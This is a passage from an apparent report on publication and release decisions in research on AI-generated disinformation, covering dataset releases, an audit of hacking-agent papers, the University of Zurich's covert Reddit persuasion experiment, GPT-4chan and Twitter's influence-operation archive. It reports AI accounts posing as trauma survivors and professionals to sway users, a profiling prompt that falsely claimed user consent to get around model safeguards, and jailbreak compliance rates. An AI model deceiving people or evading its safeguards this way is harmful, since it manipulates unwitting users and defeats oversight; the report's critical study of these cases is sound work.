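| Chong and colleagues | Generation code, settings and prompts | All 10,170 claims | People could misuse the claims, and researchers can rerun the method |
| Becker and colleagues | All 10,278 passages, code and prompts | Nothing stated | Harmless topics, and little beyond what a chatbot writes on request |
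| Kanaan and colleagues | Test protocol, scoring rules and analysis code (promised) | The false notices, available on request | To minimise misuse |
| Jose and colleagues | Prompts | Training data, available on request | The study helps attackers only marginally, and the data is for research and development |
| Cuevas and colleagues | Attack-writing code, in an open-source package | Nothing stated | Defenders need a method that scales |
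| Upravitelev and colleagues | Code | Nothing stated | The team used only models that were already public |
| Modzelewski and colleagues | Articles, labels, prompts and code | Nothing stated | The data supports fact-checkers and researchers, with a request for ethical use |

Of these papers, MPCG and MINT differ most in what they released. Both teams used a Llama model to write about 10,000 false or slanted texts for testing automated systems. Chong and colleagues (MPCG) published the generator but none of the texts, while Becker and colleagues (MINT) published everything.

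The subject matter explains some of the difference, since MPCG's claims are about American politics and MINT's passages are mostly about trivia and reasoning puzzles. But withholding the claims does little to stop an operator, who can use the code to generate more. Chong and colleagues generated and labelled all 10,170 claims in about two days on one graphics processor. They write that publishing the code lets researchers repeat the work "under controlled settings", but they cannot control who downloads it.

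Withholding the claims makes the study harder to check. The team had another Llama model decide whether each new claim was true, half true or false, using PolitiFact's evidence about the original claim. If that model chose the wrong label, a detector that answered correctly would count as wrong. Some of the 49.7% drop could therefore come from bad labels, as the team partly acknowledges. Outsiders would need the withheld claims to find out how much, because rerunning the code would probably produce different claims with different errors.

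Jose and colleagues made a similarly odd choice. They printed the prompts that got models to write propaganda, but they share the data used to train a model to stop only on request. The data pairs propagandistic and non-propagandistic articles on the same subject. Somebody could reverse the pairs to train a model to prefer propaganda, which would be a good reason to check who receives them, but the ethics statement doesn't mention this risk. The restriction mostly inconveniences defenders, because an operator would have little need for such training. GPT-4o and Mistral Small 3 already wrote articles that the classifier labelled as propaganda 99% of the time.

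### "A chatbot could write this anyway"

Becker and colleagues justify releasing MINT partly on the grounds that its passages "offer little beyond what a general-purpose LLM produces on request." Other papers contain some evidence for this marginal uplift argument. GPT-4, o1, o3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet all refused the propaganda prompt that Jose and colleagues used, but three other well-known models accepted it, so an operator could switch to one of those. Upravitelev and colleagues compared a standard version of Google's Gemma 3 with one whose safety training had been removed. Each wrote 170 imitation disinformation texts without refusing once.

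The argument is convincing for finished text, but less so for software, which can save an operator work that a chatbot does not do unprompted. Cuevas and colleagues come closest to measuring this, because they compared their software with simpler methods:

| Material given to the model that writes the requests | GPT-4o complied | Llama 3.1 70B complied |
|---|---|---|
| One fact-checked claim | 69% | 59% |
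| All the claims in a story | 86% | 70% |
| A map of the story's people and places | 90% | 79% |

Most of the improvement on GPT-4o came from using a group of related claims, which anyone can copy from fact-checking websites. The map of people and places, the most original part of the method, added only about four percentage points. It helps defenders more, because it shows which public figures and religious or political groups the false stories in a country tend to target. This makes a fairly good case for release. But the percentages measure only how often a model complied, not whether its tweets would have persuaded anyone.

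Researchers can also overestimate how dangerous their synthetic text is. Kanaan and colleagues asked four models to write misleading narratives about elections, health and other subjects. One of the four, GPT-4o mini, also judged the narratives and kept the 8,201 it rated credible and shareable enough. Two annotators checked 150 of these and found that 114 were true, 28 were unverifiable, 8 were misleading and none was verifiably false. The annotators often disagreed about whether a text was true or unverifiable, but they agreed completely on which texts were a problem. If the team had withheld the collection as "synthetic misinformation", it would mostly have withheld accurate statements.

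The false notices that Kanaan and colleagues do withhold are more dangerous, because the team designed them to be false and to ask for specific actions. They are still not clearly worse than what is already in circulation. The assistants acted on them about as often as on 100 real scam text messages from an existing archive, though the models rated the invented notices about one point more credible on a seven-point scale. The notices also use fictional organisations and links that do not work, so a scammer would have to rewrite them. Making people ask for them is reasonable, but publishing them would probably have done little harm.

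### Harmless topics

Becker and colleagues also argue that MINT is safe because it avoids subjects such as health and elections. Their results support this. A false passage written for the question being asked lowered a model's accuracy by 12 to 43 percentage points. A false passage written for a different question usually lowered it by no more than 6 points, though in one case by 19. The passages therefore mislead mainly when paired with the test questions they were written for, and an influence operator has no use for false answers to quiz questions.

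The propaganda and conspiracy styles were not especially effective. No style changed the odds of a wrong answer by more than about a third compared with a plain false statement.

But the choice of topic makes only the passages safer to release. The team also published the instructions that produced each style, which would work just as well for a false story about a vaccine. The better defence of releasing the instructions is that they are short and easy to write.

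MINT also includes quality labels from two other AI models, which judged whether each passage contradicted the right answer and supported the wrong one. On two of the three types of question, passages that passed this check reduced accuracy three to seven times as much as passages that failed it. In a collection of election propaganda, labels like these would show an operator which texts were strongest, and there would be a good case for withholding the labels even if the texts were public. MINT's passages concern quiz questions, so its labels only help researchers choose their test material.

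### The need for scale

Cuevas and colleagues admit that bad actors could use their software to write disinformation suited to a particular language and culture. They published it because they think defenders need a method that works in many countries. Most safety testing is in English, and translating American test questions is not enough. For example, none of the people who appeared most often in false stories in India were among the top names for the United States. Fact-checkers publish in more than 70 countries, so the method could spread quickly.

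The weakness of this argument is that scale helps operators too, and they can be less careful. A team member who knew the language and culture reviewed every request and removed those that were incoherent or not misinformation. Defenders need that step because they can't learn anything about a model's safety from a faulty test, but an operator who is content with a few bad tweets can skip it. The local detail might also be most useful to a foreign operator who knows little about the country, though they could read the same fact-checks.

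Defenders also have to be able to act on what they find. OpenAI can change how ChatGPT handles a story that becomes popular before an election, but nobody can update the copies of Llama that people have already downloaded, as Cuevas and colleagues point out. The software therefore helps companies that run their own models most, and their red teams could have received it privately. Publishing it openly mainly benefits universities and fact-checkers in countries that those companies neglect.

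### Usage notices

Some teams publish material and ask people to use it ethically. Modzelewski and colleagues warn that malicious actors might study their MALINT dataset to write disinformation that is harder to spot. They strongly encourage ethical use and describe the dataset as solely for research. But they chose the Creative Commons licence CC BY 4.0, which allows any use, including commercial use, as long as users credit the source. Ignoring their request would therefore not breach the licence.

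Even a binding notice would do little to stop people who hide their identity for a living. It can influence companies and universities, which worry about their reputations and legal liability, so it might keep a marketing firm from careless misuse. Adding a notice to a safe release is reasonable, but it cannot make a dangerous release safe.

MALINT is probably safe enough without one. All its articles were already on the open web, so operators gain only the fact-checkers' judgements. Defenders gain more. Modzelewski and colleagues found that asking a model to analyse an article's possible malicious aims before judging it improved detection by an average of 9% across five English datasets, and other researchers can repeat that test because the labels are public.

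### Who reads the requests?

Kanaan and colleagues write that they will provide their notices to researchers who ask, but they do not say who decides, explain how applicants can show that they are researchers, or set terms for storing and sharing the files. Jose and colleagues limit their data to research and development but do not describe any checks either. Both groups presumably read the emailed requests and use their own judgement.

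Vetting people who request access is difficult. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and civil society groups, points out that anyone can claim to be a researcher. Checking those claims takes time and can lead to accusations of gatekeeping. A couple of authors handling requests by email have even fewer resources for this than the Grover team had for its application form. They may also change jobs, after which requests may go unanswered.

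Neither paper reports on refused requests, which is understandable because authors write their ethics statements before requests arrive. They could later publish a short log of how many requests they received, how many they approved and why they turned people down. Without one, outsiders cannot tell whether a team vets requests carefully, sends the file to everybody or never replies. Papers with the same access statement could therefore offer very different levels of protection.

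Outside experts would make the system more credible. The Partnership on AI has suggested a pool of experts, bound by confidentiality agreements, who could advise researchers on difficult publication decisions. They could also decide on requests for data, which would spare authors the work and reduce the risk that they favour applicants they know.

### Rules for authors

The Partnership on AI published six voluntary recommendations on responsible publication in 2021. It asked individual researchers to disclose more about their work and to make it normal to discuss its consequences. It asked research leaders to review those consequences earlier in a project and to praise staff who identify harmful ones. It asked conferences and journals to consider consequences in peer review and to create a separate review process for risky papers. Conferences have since made parts of these recommendations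 mandatory, mostly the parts about disclosure.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) runs many of the conferences where researchers present work on machine-written text. In 2025, its authors had to state on a checklist whether they had discussed the risks of their work, such as disinformation and fake profiles. They also had to answer a question about the licence or terms of use for anything they released, but they could answer both questions properly and still publish a dangerous tool.

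In 2020, NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, began requiring authors to discuss the social impact of their work. In its 2025 checklist, it encouraged them to share code and data but let them answer "no" unless the code or data was central to the paper, as with a new benchmark. It also told them to put safeguards, such as usage terms or restricted access, on data and models with a high risk of misuse.

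USENIX Security, a leading computer security conference, has stricter rules. *Recognition Without Mitigation* (Happe and Cito, 2025, revised 2026) compared the 2026 ethics rules of six security conferences. Only USENIX Security required all four of these from every author: a titled ethics section, an analysis of everyone the work affects, a comparison of benefits and harms, and a description of mitigations. Authors who offer no mitigation must list the risks they have left open and state their decision to go ahead with the research. All six conferences reserve the right to reject papers that do not comply.

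Since 2025, USENIX Security has also expected authors to share their artefacts by default and to justify anything they hold back.

### When sharing and caution collide

A duty to share artefacts and a duty to limit harm can require opposite decisions about the same dataset. If Chong and colleagues had submitted MPCG to USENIX Security, the sharing rule would have called for publishing their 10,170 claims, which other researchers need to check the drop in detectors' scores. The ethics rule would have called for describing how they limit misuse, and the only measure they describe is withholding the claims. The conference allows justified exceptions, so they could comply with both rules, but they would have to convince reviewers of a risk that nobody has measured.

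The conflict between withholding risky material and meeting publication rules is worse for a paper whose main contribution is a dataset. Under the 2025 NeurIPS rules, researchers submitting a new benchmark had to share it, though they could restrict access if they had somebody to vet applicants. The Partnership on AI describes a hypothetical team that decides publishing its training data would be irresponsible and then has its paper rejected because the conference requires all data to be public. In another of its examples, the team discovers the risk halfway through a project that it has promised its funder to publish in full.

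Lenient rules, however, make safety an easy excuse for withholding material. The Partnership on AI also imagines a company that presents a restrictive policy as responsible publication when its real aim is to protect its intellectual property. Academics may similarly want to keep a dataset for their next paper or hide mistakes in it. Reviewers who see only a sentence about misuse cannot tell which motive applies.

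A partial release would often satisfy both duties. Chong and colleagues could publish a random sample of 400 claims with their labels and the detectors' answers. Independent fact-checkers could then estimate the share of wrong labels to within about five percentage points. An operator would gain 400 short political statements, which are of almost no use when the code can generate thousands more. Reviewers could also see the whole collection in confidence. The Partnership on AI raises a related idea for the discussion of risks, which authors could submit to reviewers without publishing, so that the paper does not give attackers ideas.

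Upravitelev and colleagues note that their method might encourage people to train models specifically to write disinformation, since better imitations make better search queries. They ask whether anyone should publish such models and how to control their release, but leave both questions to future work. Releasing only a small sample would not be enough, because other researchers would need the model itself to repeat the search. One option is to host the model on a monitored server, though a university team would have to pay for the server and keep it running.

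### An audit of hacking agents

Nobody seems to have counted how often authors of propaganda research who acknowledge a risk do something about it, but Happe and Cito did so for a neighbouring field. They examined papers that introduce autonomous hacking agents, systems in which a language model chooses and carries out the steps of a break-in. Someone with bad intentions can use a published agent against a real victim, much as an operator can use a bot framework on a real platform.

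Happe and Cito searched Scopus, a database of academic publications, and kept 35 of 215 results. Many papers in the field appear only as preprints, so they also looked at 186 later works that cited two influential early papers, and kept 19. They left out benchmarks, chatbots that only give advice, and industry reports. They scored the 54 papers on eleven points, such as whether the authors mentioned misuse, protected their test environment, released their code or gave advice to defenders. Happe did the scoring and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two language models scored the papers separately, and the researchers reviewed every disagreement.

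Of the 54 papers, 31 (57%) acknowledged that people could misuse the work. Only 8 (15%) contained a concrete countermeasure, which Happe and Cito defined as reporting a vulnerability or a safety bypass, restricting access for security reasons, or giving defenders advice specific to AI attackers. Of the 31 papers that mentioned misuse, 7 contained a concrete countermeasure, 9 had only general advice, such as keeping systems secure, and 15 had neither.

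Researchers were much better at protecting themselves, and 49 papers described safeguards for the experiment, such as running the agent in an isolated network. These measures prevent accidents in the laboratory but offer no protection once somebody else has the code.

| Release decision | Papers | Share of 54 |
|---|---|---|
| Published the code | 21 | 39% |
| Published attack prompts but not the full code | 6 | 11% |
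| Withheld or restricted the code for security reasons | 4 | 7% |
| Did not mention availability | 23 | 43% |

Papers that released code or prompts were more likely to acknowledge misuse than those that did not (70% against 44%), possibly because teams feel more need to defend a release than a decision to withhold material. An ethics statement is therefore poor evidence of restraint, and a paper without one may be less dangerous than a paper with one.

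Happe and Cito also found nine papers in which researchers got round a model's safety rules, and none reported telling the company that made the model. This is a missed chance for coordinated disclosure, because the company can respond. Researchers who find a prompt that reliably gets a hosted model to write propaganda could likewise tell its developer before they publish the prompt. This would help less with an open-weight model, because old copies stay in use.

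The audit covers only what authors wrote down. A team that contacted a company privately without mentioning it would count as having done nothing, and some of the 23 silent teams may have withheld their code out of caution. Happe and Cito also tested a very generous reading, which counted every unreleased system and all general advice as a countermeasure, and laboratory precautions as a sign that the authors recognised the danger. On that reading, authors recognised the risk in 52 papers and took countermeasures in 38. Happe and Cito build hacking agents themselves, and one of their own papers was a starting point for the search, so they were partly auditing their own work and their field's habits.

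Happe and Cito doubt that the 2026 conference rules will close the gap. Authors can meet most of the requirements by describing who might be harmed, without preventing any of the harm. At USENIX Security, for example, a team could list "operators may reuse our prompts" as an unmitigated risk and print the prompts anyway. Happe and Cito want conferences to ask explicitly about release conditions and advice for defenders. The question about release conditions could also require teams that share data on request to name the person who decides on requests.

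## The University of Zurich's covert experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to post 1,783 comments on r/changemyview, the Reddit forum whose old threads Olejnik later used offline. The accounts argued with people who did not know they were in an experiment, whereas the builders of CounterCloud and IO Factory kept their bots away from the public. The Zurich researchers shared a short draft of their results, but after a public outcry they decided not to publish the study. The main objection was to how they had obtained their findings, unlike in the earlier cases, where people argued about what a tool or dataset might allow others to do.

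### How the accounts argued

The anonymous draft *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025) describes a largely automated system. It skipped posts that required knowledge of anything after 2023 and assigned the others at random to one of three versions. The generic version received only the post. The personalised version received the post and its author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and political orientation, which another language model had guessed from the author's last 100 posts and comments. The community-aligned version used a model fine-tuned on past comments that had changed people's minds. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, had a model pick the best in a knockout tournament, and posted the winner after a random delay of ten minutes to three hours.

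The accounts often invented a life story to support their arguments. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reports that one claimed to be a male survivor of statutory rape and another wrote "as a Black man" criticising the Black Lives Matter movement. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* describes others that posed as doctors, lawyers and veterans, and one that argued for killing people born with severe disabilities. The researchers said that one of them had read every comment, which would include these, before it went online to make sure it was not harmful or unethical.

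In the prompt for guessing users' traits, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent and donated their data. 404 Media printed the prompt in *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. Alpert and Adams (2025) argue in *We can’t tell if we’re being persuaded by a person* that the researchers included the claim to get around the models' safety restrictions.

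### What a delta measures

Users of r/changemyview can award a "delta" (Δ) to the author of a reply that changes their view. Deltas are a convenient outcome measure because users already award them on the forum, so researchers don't have to ask them anything. The team counted how many of its comments earned a delta and compared the result with direct replies by ordinary users.

| Who wrote the reply | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
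|---|---|---|
| Personalised version | 18.0% | 13–25% |
| Generic version | 16.8% | 12–23% |
| Community-aligned version | 9.0% | 5–14% |
| Ordinary users | 2.7% | 2–3% |

The researchers summarised this as three to six times the human rate. They also compared the accounts with individual users who had posted at least 30 comments in the previous year. The personalised version outperformed about 99% of these users and about 98% of the experts, defined as users with at least 30 earlier deltas.

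Profiling users was the most intrusive part of the study, and it made little difference. The personalised version did 1.2 percentage points better than the generic one, and their confidence intervals overlap almost completely. If each version had a third of the posts in the analysis, the gap is about two deltas.

The size of the lead over ordinary users is also uncertain. The accounts commented on 1,061 posts, but the team excluded 583 of them because the posts disappeared after the bots had replied. People who delete a post have often lost interest or disliked how the discussion went, so they probably award few deltas, and leaving them out raises the success rate. The draft does not explain whether the human figure also excludes deleted posts. On the remaining 478 posts, the accounts earned roughly 70 deltas, or 14.6%. If the deleted posts produced none, the rate over all 1,061 is 6.6%,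 which is about 2.4 times the human rate instead of more than five times. The Decoder's totals for the whole experiment, 137 deltas for 1,783 comments, give a similar 7.7%. The accounts probably beat the average reply, but perhaps by much less than the headlines suggested.

The average reply is also a weak baseline, since many people comment casually, while the system posted the best of 16 drafts. The system could lie, too. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, found that 43% of the comments in a public archive of the experiment claimed a personal identity, such as a profession or an experience of trauma. Some of the system's advantage may therefore have come from false testimony, which a dishonest person could also have used. The experiment had no comparison that would separate the effect of AI from the effect of lying.

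A delta is weak evidence of a lasting change in opinion. Users can award one for a point they had not considered, and nobody checked a month later whether they still held the new view. Unlike most targets of an influence operation, people who post on r/changemyview have also asked to hear the other side. Alpert and Adams point out that the researchers did not control for bots and trolls, so some of the users the accounts persuaded may have been language models too. The system skipped posts about recent events, so the results do not cover the breaking news that many real campaigns exploit.

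### How many accounts Reddit caught

The researchers reported that users never raised concerns that the comments might be AI-generated, and suggested that networks of AI bots could blend into online communities. Reddit, however, removed 21 of the 34 accounts, Alpert and Adams report. A Reddit spokesperson said the company had identified most of the accounts before the researchers disclosed the experiment, according to Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*.

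This is better than the average in the Riga experiment, where platforms removed about half of a set of much cruder accounts, although the two figures cover different periods. It also weakens the draft's conclusion, which considered only what users noticed. But 13 accounts survived, and a real operator could have replaced the other 21. Alpert and Adams say the order of events is unclear, and ask why Reddit did not act against all the accounts until the moderators complained.

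### Advice that the researchers could ignore

Swiss law requires a cantonal ethics committee to approve research on diseases and on the structure and function of the human body. Studies that collect only behavioural data usually fall outside that law, according to the University of Zurich's *Wegeleitung für Ethik-Anträge an die Ethikkommission der Philosophischen Fakultät* (2025), a guide for researchers in its Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences. The faculty's own ethics committee reviews them instead.

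In April 2024 that committee received an application for four studies on whether AI could reduce polarisation in political discussions. It called the one involving AI accounts in online forums "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible, and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers did not follow the last two recommendations. A university spokesperson told 404 Media that the committee's assessments are not legally binding. In the draft, the researchers wrote simply that the committee had approved the study.

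The researchers also seem to have changed the study after the ethics committee reviewed it. The moderators of r/changemyview and Alpert and Adams say the committee had reviewed a plan for arguments based on people's values, and that the researchers added the personal profiles without going back to the committee. The faculty's 2025 guide shows how this can happen. One application can cover several studies over up to four years, and researchers must submit a new one only if a change turns a "no" on the ethics checklist into a "yes", which they have to check themselves.

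The university also disputes that it was responsible for the experiment. According to Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries*, the university said the lead researcher left in September 2024 and started the Reddit study only afterwards. By this account, the approval remained in place after the researcher left the job that had given the committee a reason to review the study. Zurich's data protection commissioner, Dominika Blonski, was concerned about the profiling of users but had not opened a formal investigation. Her office first had to work out whether to investigate the university or the individuals.

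Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, said in Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025) that a committee can waive consent only if the risk is low, no other method can answer the question, and the knowledge is worth it. Researchers must then tell participants as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Hurst would also have required the moderators' permission, as a researcher asks a school before studying its pupils. Because of the invented trauma counsellor, the study would probably not have counted as low-risk, though Hurst said a reviewer might not have foreseen that persona.

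OpenAI had already tested its models' persuasiveness without a live experiment, by asking recruited testers to rate replies to posts from a downloaded copy of r/changemyview. This method doesn't fully replace a live experiment, because it measures what testers think of an argument rather than whether the original poster changed their mind. But its existence makes waiving consent harder to justify.

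### Disclosure after the experiment

The researchers contacted the moderators on March 17, 2025, when they had finished collecting data and it was too late for anyone to refuse. They apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI-generated comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure "would have rendered the study unfeasible". The forum's users learned about the experiment 40 days later, on April 26, when the moderators published a post about it. Jaidka and Ahmed's abstract describes the experiment as halted by the backlash, but their own timeline shows that it had already ended.

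The moderators had already complained to the university and asked it to block publication. The university replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning. It argued that suppressing the project would be disproportionate because it yielded important insights at minimal risk, and added that it had no power to stop publication. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, disagreed about the risk and called the study one of the worst violations of research ethics she had seen. Sarah Gilbert of Cornell University worried that people might stop taking part in the forum if they suspected they were arguing with bots. Retraction Watch reported both reactions.

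On April 28 Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced formal legal demands against the university and the researchers. Within about a day the university said the researchers had decided, of their own accord, not to publish. The researchers later offered a "full and deeply felt apology" and said they had permanently stopped using the dataset. They may well have regretted the study, but their decision is weak evidence that a norm against publishing such work held them back, because it came right after a legal threat and their university had earlier told the moderators that publication would be acceptable.

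### Ethics review since 2025

The university promised a stricter review process, in which the faculty's committee would coordinate with online communities before experiments on platforms. The faculty guide, dated September 24, 2025, requires researchers to explain any deception to participants immediately after collecting the data, and to get each person's written consent to use data collected covertly. The Reddit study met neither requirement. The guide does not mention online communities, moderators or platform rules, so the university may have made the promised change in another document or in the committee's practice.

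Researchers elsewhere have not settled on a rule. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots on Reddit* (July 2026) used automated accounts, some posing as human, to give awards to Reddit users without their consent. This deception was much milder than inventing a rape to win an argument. The researchers thought it pointless to message users privately afterwards, because few would remember a single award. They planned instead to describe the experiment and list its accounts in a public post once the study came out. That post would reach few of the people involved, and much later than the Zurich guide allows.

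Communities can also force a retraction. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* reports that researchers withdrew another paper on an online community after extensive complaints, even though they had said they had ethical approval. A 2021 study found that only 13.9% of the Reddit research it examined mentioned an ethics review.

### What circulated anyway

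The decision not to publish came after most of the material was already public.

| Material | What happened to it |
|---|---|
| Draft with the headline results | The researchers took it offline, but Retraction Watch kept a copy online |
| Instructions given to the models | The researchers had published them, and 404 Media reprinted the profiling prompt |
| List of accounts | The moderators published it, and Reddit suspended the accounts |
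| Archive of 1,532 AI-written comments | The moderators released it with Reddit's permission, and Jaidka and Ahmed later published a labelled version |
| Record of which version wrote each comment | Not public |

Withdrawing the paper hindered people who wanted to check the results more than operators who wanted to copy the method. The draft and prompts needed to copy it were easy to find, but checking the results requires knowing which version wrote each comment, which posts the team dropped and which comments earned a delta.

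Jaidka and Ahmed's study shows what defenders can still learn from the archive. They had a Llama model label each comment and found that 75% cited outside sources such as studies or laws, 65% appealed to personal experience, and 93% contained some disagreement. Earlier studies of human counter-arguments on the forum found that most contained no claim to authority. A comment that disagrees firmly, cites a study and adds a relevant life story could therefore deserve a closer look. But the comparison uses other researchers' samples rather than human replies from the same threads, and many honest users write like this. The forum also requires every direct reply to challenge the original post, which explains some of the disagreement.

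The paper's claims about psychological manipulation are less convincing. Its abstract lists confirmation bias first among the mental shortcuts that the comments exploited, but only 24% of comments have that label, and four others are more common. The archive also doesn't link individual comments to deltas, so it can't show that any of these techniques changed anyone's mind.

The archive is a sensible partial release. It contains what the bots wrote and leaves out the replies, and the forum's moderators chose to publish it. It still carries some privacy risk because the bots were responding to real people's posts, and a personalised comment could reveal what the model had guessed about somebody's ethnicity or politics.

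### Whether to publish findings from an improper study

Supporters of publication can argue that the harm has already happened, and that withholding the results would waste whatever the deception produced without undoing it. Platforms would benefit from knowing how often AI accounts succeed outside a laboratory, which ones escape detection, and whether profiling users helps. The finding on profiling might even be reassuring, since it seems to have added almost nothing. Jaidka and Ahmed defend their use of the comments on similar grounds, arguing that ignoring such episodes does not reduce the risk.

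Peer review could also have corrected the study's most quoted claim, that AI was three to six times as persuasive as people. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* and many other outlets repeated it, which is an attention hazard. A reviewer would probably have asked about the 583 missing posts and the lack of any advantage from personalisation. Without a paper, the claim still circulates and nobody is responsible for defending or correcting it.

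The moderators' main argument against publication was that it would "dramatically encourage further intrusion by researchers." Their statement, which BroBible's *Researchers Facing Possible Legal Action After Performing Unauthorized AI Experiment* quotes, also called non-publication a reasonable consequence. Academics depend on publications for jobs and grants. If a journal accepts a study that could only be done by breaking the rules, researchers who asked permission and were refused are at a disadvantage.

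They also disputed that the knowledge was needed. In a passage that Willison quoted, they wrote that the risks of manipulation by language models were already extensively studied and that "it has not been done before" was no excuse. Work published since then supports them. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) paired consenting participants with either a person or an AI without revealing which. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), participants agreed in advance that they might encounter persuasive information, and a monitoring system alerted the team to sensitive exchanges. As the titles indicate, the results differ, so the effect of AI persuasion probably depends a lot on the setting. Asking for consent has a drawback, because people who expect persuasion may resist it. But a covert study with a flawed comparison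 is not obviously more informative than an open study with a good one. Dominique Sprumont, who chairs the research ethics commission of the Swiss canton of Vaud, called the scientific quality of the Zurich project "more than dubious" and added that bad science is bad ethics.

Blocking publication also has limits as a deterrent. It works only if researchers know in advance that they will not be able to publish, and here the university had refused to rule that out. The researchers also kept their names off the draft, which reduced the credit they could earn from it. The formal warning and the involvement of Reddit's lawyers probably worried other academics more than the loss of one paper.

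The two sides' concerns are partly compatible, because findings can be released without crediting the people who produced them. The researchers could have handed their records to an independent team, which would have removed anything about individual users, checked the results and published them under its own name, with no benefit to the original researchers' careers. The independent team would still have needed to ask the affected users for permission to use their deltas, and some might have refused. The researchers ruled this out by ending all use of the dataset, at least if they keep their word. In *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest*, a statement for the Coalition for Independent Technology Research, Gilbert, Zimmer and Matias judged the experiment unquestionably unethical but defended the value of experiments done openly.

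### Alabama and GPT-4chan

Two earlier experiments on the live internet led to different decisions about release. In December 2018 the New York Times revealed that a small group of Democratic-leaning technology specialists had imitated Russian tactics during Alabama's 2017 special election for the US Senate. They had run a Facebook page that posed as the work of conservative Alabamians and tried to divide supporters of Roy Moore, the Republican candidate. Their internal report also claimed they had planted the idea that a Russian botnet was supporting Moore. Jonathon Morgan, who took part and ran the security firm New Knowledge, described it as a small experiment to learn how such tactics worked. Moore lost by about 22,000 votes. The project's budget was about $100,000 in a race that cost tens of millions, and there is no good evidence that it changed the result.

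The Alabama group had kept its report private, so defenders learned nothing from it until journalists obtained it. The Zurich researchers at least planned to disclose their study and publish it. The Alabama group had no such plan, which makes it hard to tell whether "experiment" was just an excuse for running an influence operation. A ban on publishing improperly obtained findings would not have discouraged the group, because such a ban affects only people who want to publish. This is a reason to rely on platform rules and election law as well as on journals.

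The GPT-4chan project produced a reusable tool as well as a finding. In 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, fine-tuned EleutherAI's open-weight model GPT-J on several years of posts from 4chan's "politically incorrect" board, which is known for racist abuse. He then had bots post thousands of messages there without telling users, and published the model's weights on Hugging Face. Kilcher said nobody had shown any harm, and noted that the model did better than GPT-J on a test of truthfulness. Critics objected that no ethics board had reviewed the experiment, and hundreds of researchers signed a statement condemning it.

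Hugging Face restricted access to the model and then disabled downloads, but left the model's page online with an explanation. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, said he would have tried to talk Kilcher out of posting on 4chan. The company had to consider separately whether Kilcher should have run the bots and whether the weights were dangerous. Even a carefully conducted study could have produced a model that writes abuse on demand, and its weights would have been just as risky by the marginal uplift test. In the Zurich case, the researchers' conduct was the greater concern, because they used mostly standard commercial models and left behind little that an operator could not have put together without them.

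## Twitter's public archive of state-backed operations

On October 17, 2018, Twitter published the posts of 4,611 accounts that it had removed for covert influence. It tied 3,841 of them to the Internet Research Agency (IRA), the Russian company whose staff had posed as Americans online around the 2016 presidential election, and thought the other 770 might have originated in Iran. The files held more than 10 million tweets and over 2 million images, videos and broadcasts. Unlike the Zurich researchers, Twitter had not deceived anyone to get this material, so its decision to publish mainly concerned the privacy of people in the files and what other operators might learn from them.

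Many of the account names were already public, but the archive added the accounts' posts. *Transparent and Accountable Platforms with Open APIs* (Bastos, 2025) recounts that Twitter first listed 2,752 Russian accounts and extended the list to 3,814 in early 2018. Since 2017, Meta had been releasing figures about networks it removed, but not what the accounts had written. When it launched the archive, Twitter said it hoped to encourage "open research and investigation". One early finding, which usernames alone could not have revealed, was that the IRA had posted far more in Russian than in English, especially while Russia was fighting in Ukraine in late 2014 and early 2015 (Los Angeles Times, *Twitter shares millions of tweets linked to Russia and Iran*, 2018).

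By July 2020 the archive covered more than 54,000 accounts and 160 million tweets, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *Understanding Information Operations with Twitter Data Launch Event* (2020). In December 2021 Twitter added 3,465 accounts from eight operations, which it attributed to Mexico, China, Russia, Tanzania, Uganda and Venezuela. X, as the company is now called, gives the archive's final size as 37 datasets from 17 countries, with more than 200 million posts and nine terabytes of media.

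Other sources give different totals. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Detect Influence Campaigns in Social Media* (2023) counts more than 141 datasets from 21 countries, and Bastos counts 57 operations and 115,474 accounts. The totals probably differ because Twitter split some operations across several files, and because some authors include later data that never became public.

### Hashed names for the public

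Twitter made two versions of the files. In the public one, it hashed the usernames and account numbers of accounts with fewer than 5,000 followers, replacing them with one-way codes, but left the posts intact. Approved researchers could get the unhashed version if they signed an agreement to use the data only for research and keep it secure.

X explains that it hashed the names in case it had included genuine people by mistake, or people whose accounts an operator had taken over. Seckin and colleagues point out that the files contain each account's whole timeline, including posts that weren't part of the campaign. If an operator hijacked the account of a nurse with 300 followers, the archive would contain years of the nurse's own posts alongside the propaganda, but an employer who searched it for the nurse's username would find nothing.

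This protection had gaps. Friends could still recognise the nurse from the posts, and accounts with more than 5,000 followers got no protection. Popular accounts attract hijackers because they come with an audience. In October 2026 the research firm Graphika flagged an account with over 200,000 followers that presented itself as a Philippine culture blog but had begun posting pro-China and divisive American content. According to *Graphika finds China-linked Spamouflage accounts posing as US voters on X* (Tang, 2026), Graphika could not tell whether somebody had hijacked the account or the owner had sold it. Under Twitter's rule, the public archive would have named the account either way.

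The codes were consistent, so researchers could still follow an account over several years or map which accounts replied to each other. They could not search for the same username on Reddit or Facebook, check whether an account they had been watching was in the archive, or use account numbers to match the files to tweets they had collected earlier. Hashing also made Twitter's mistakes harder to find, because a journalist could not contact the person behind a code and ask who they were. X offers an appeal form to anyone who thinks their account is in the archive by mistake, but a successful appeal cannot change copies people have already downloaded.

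### The consortium

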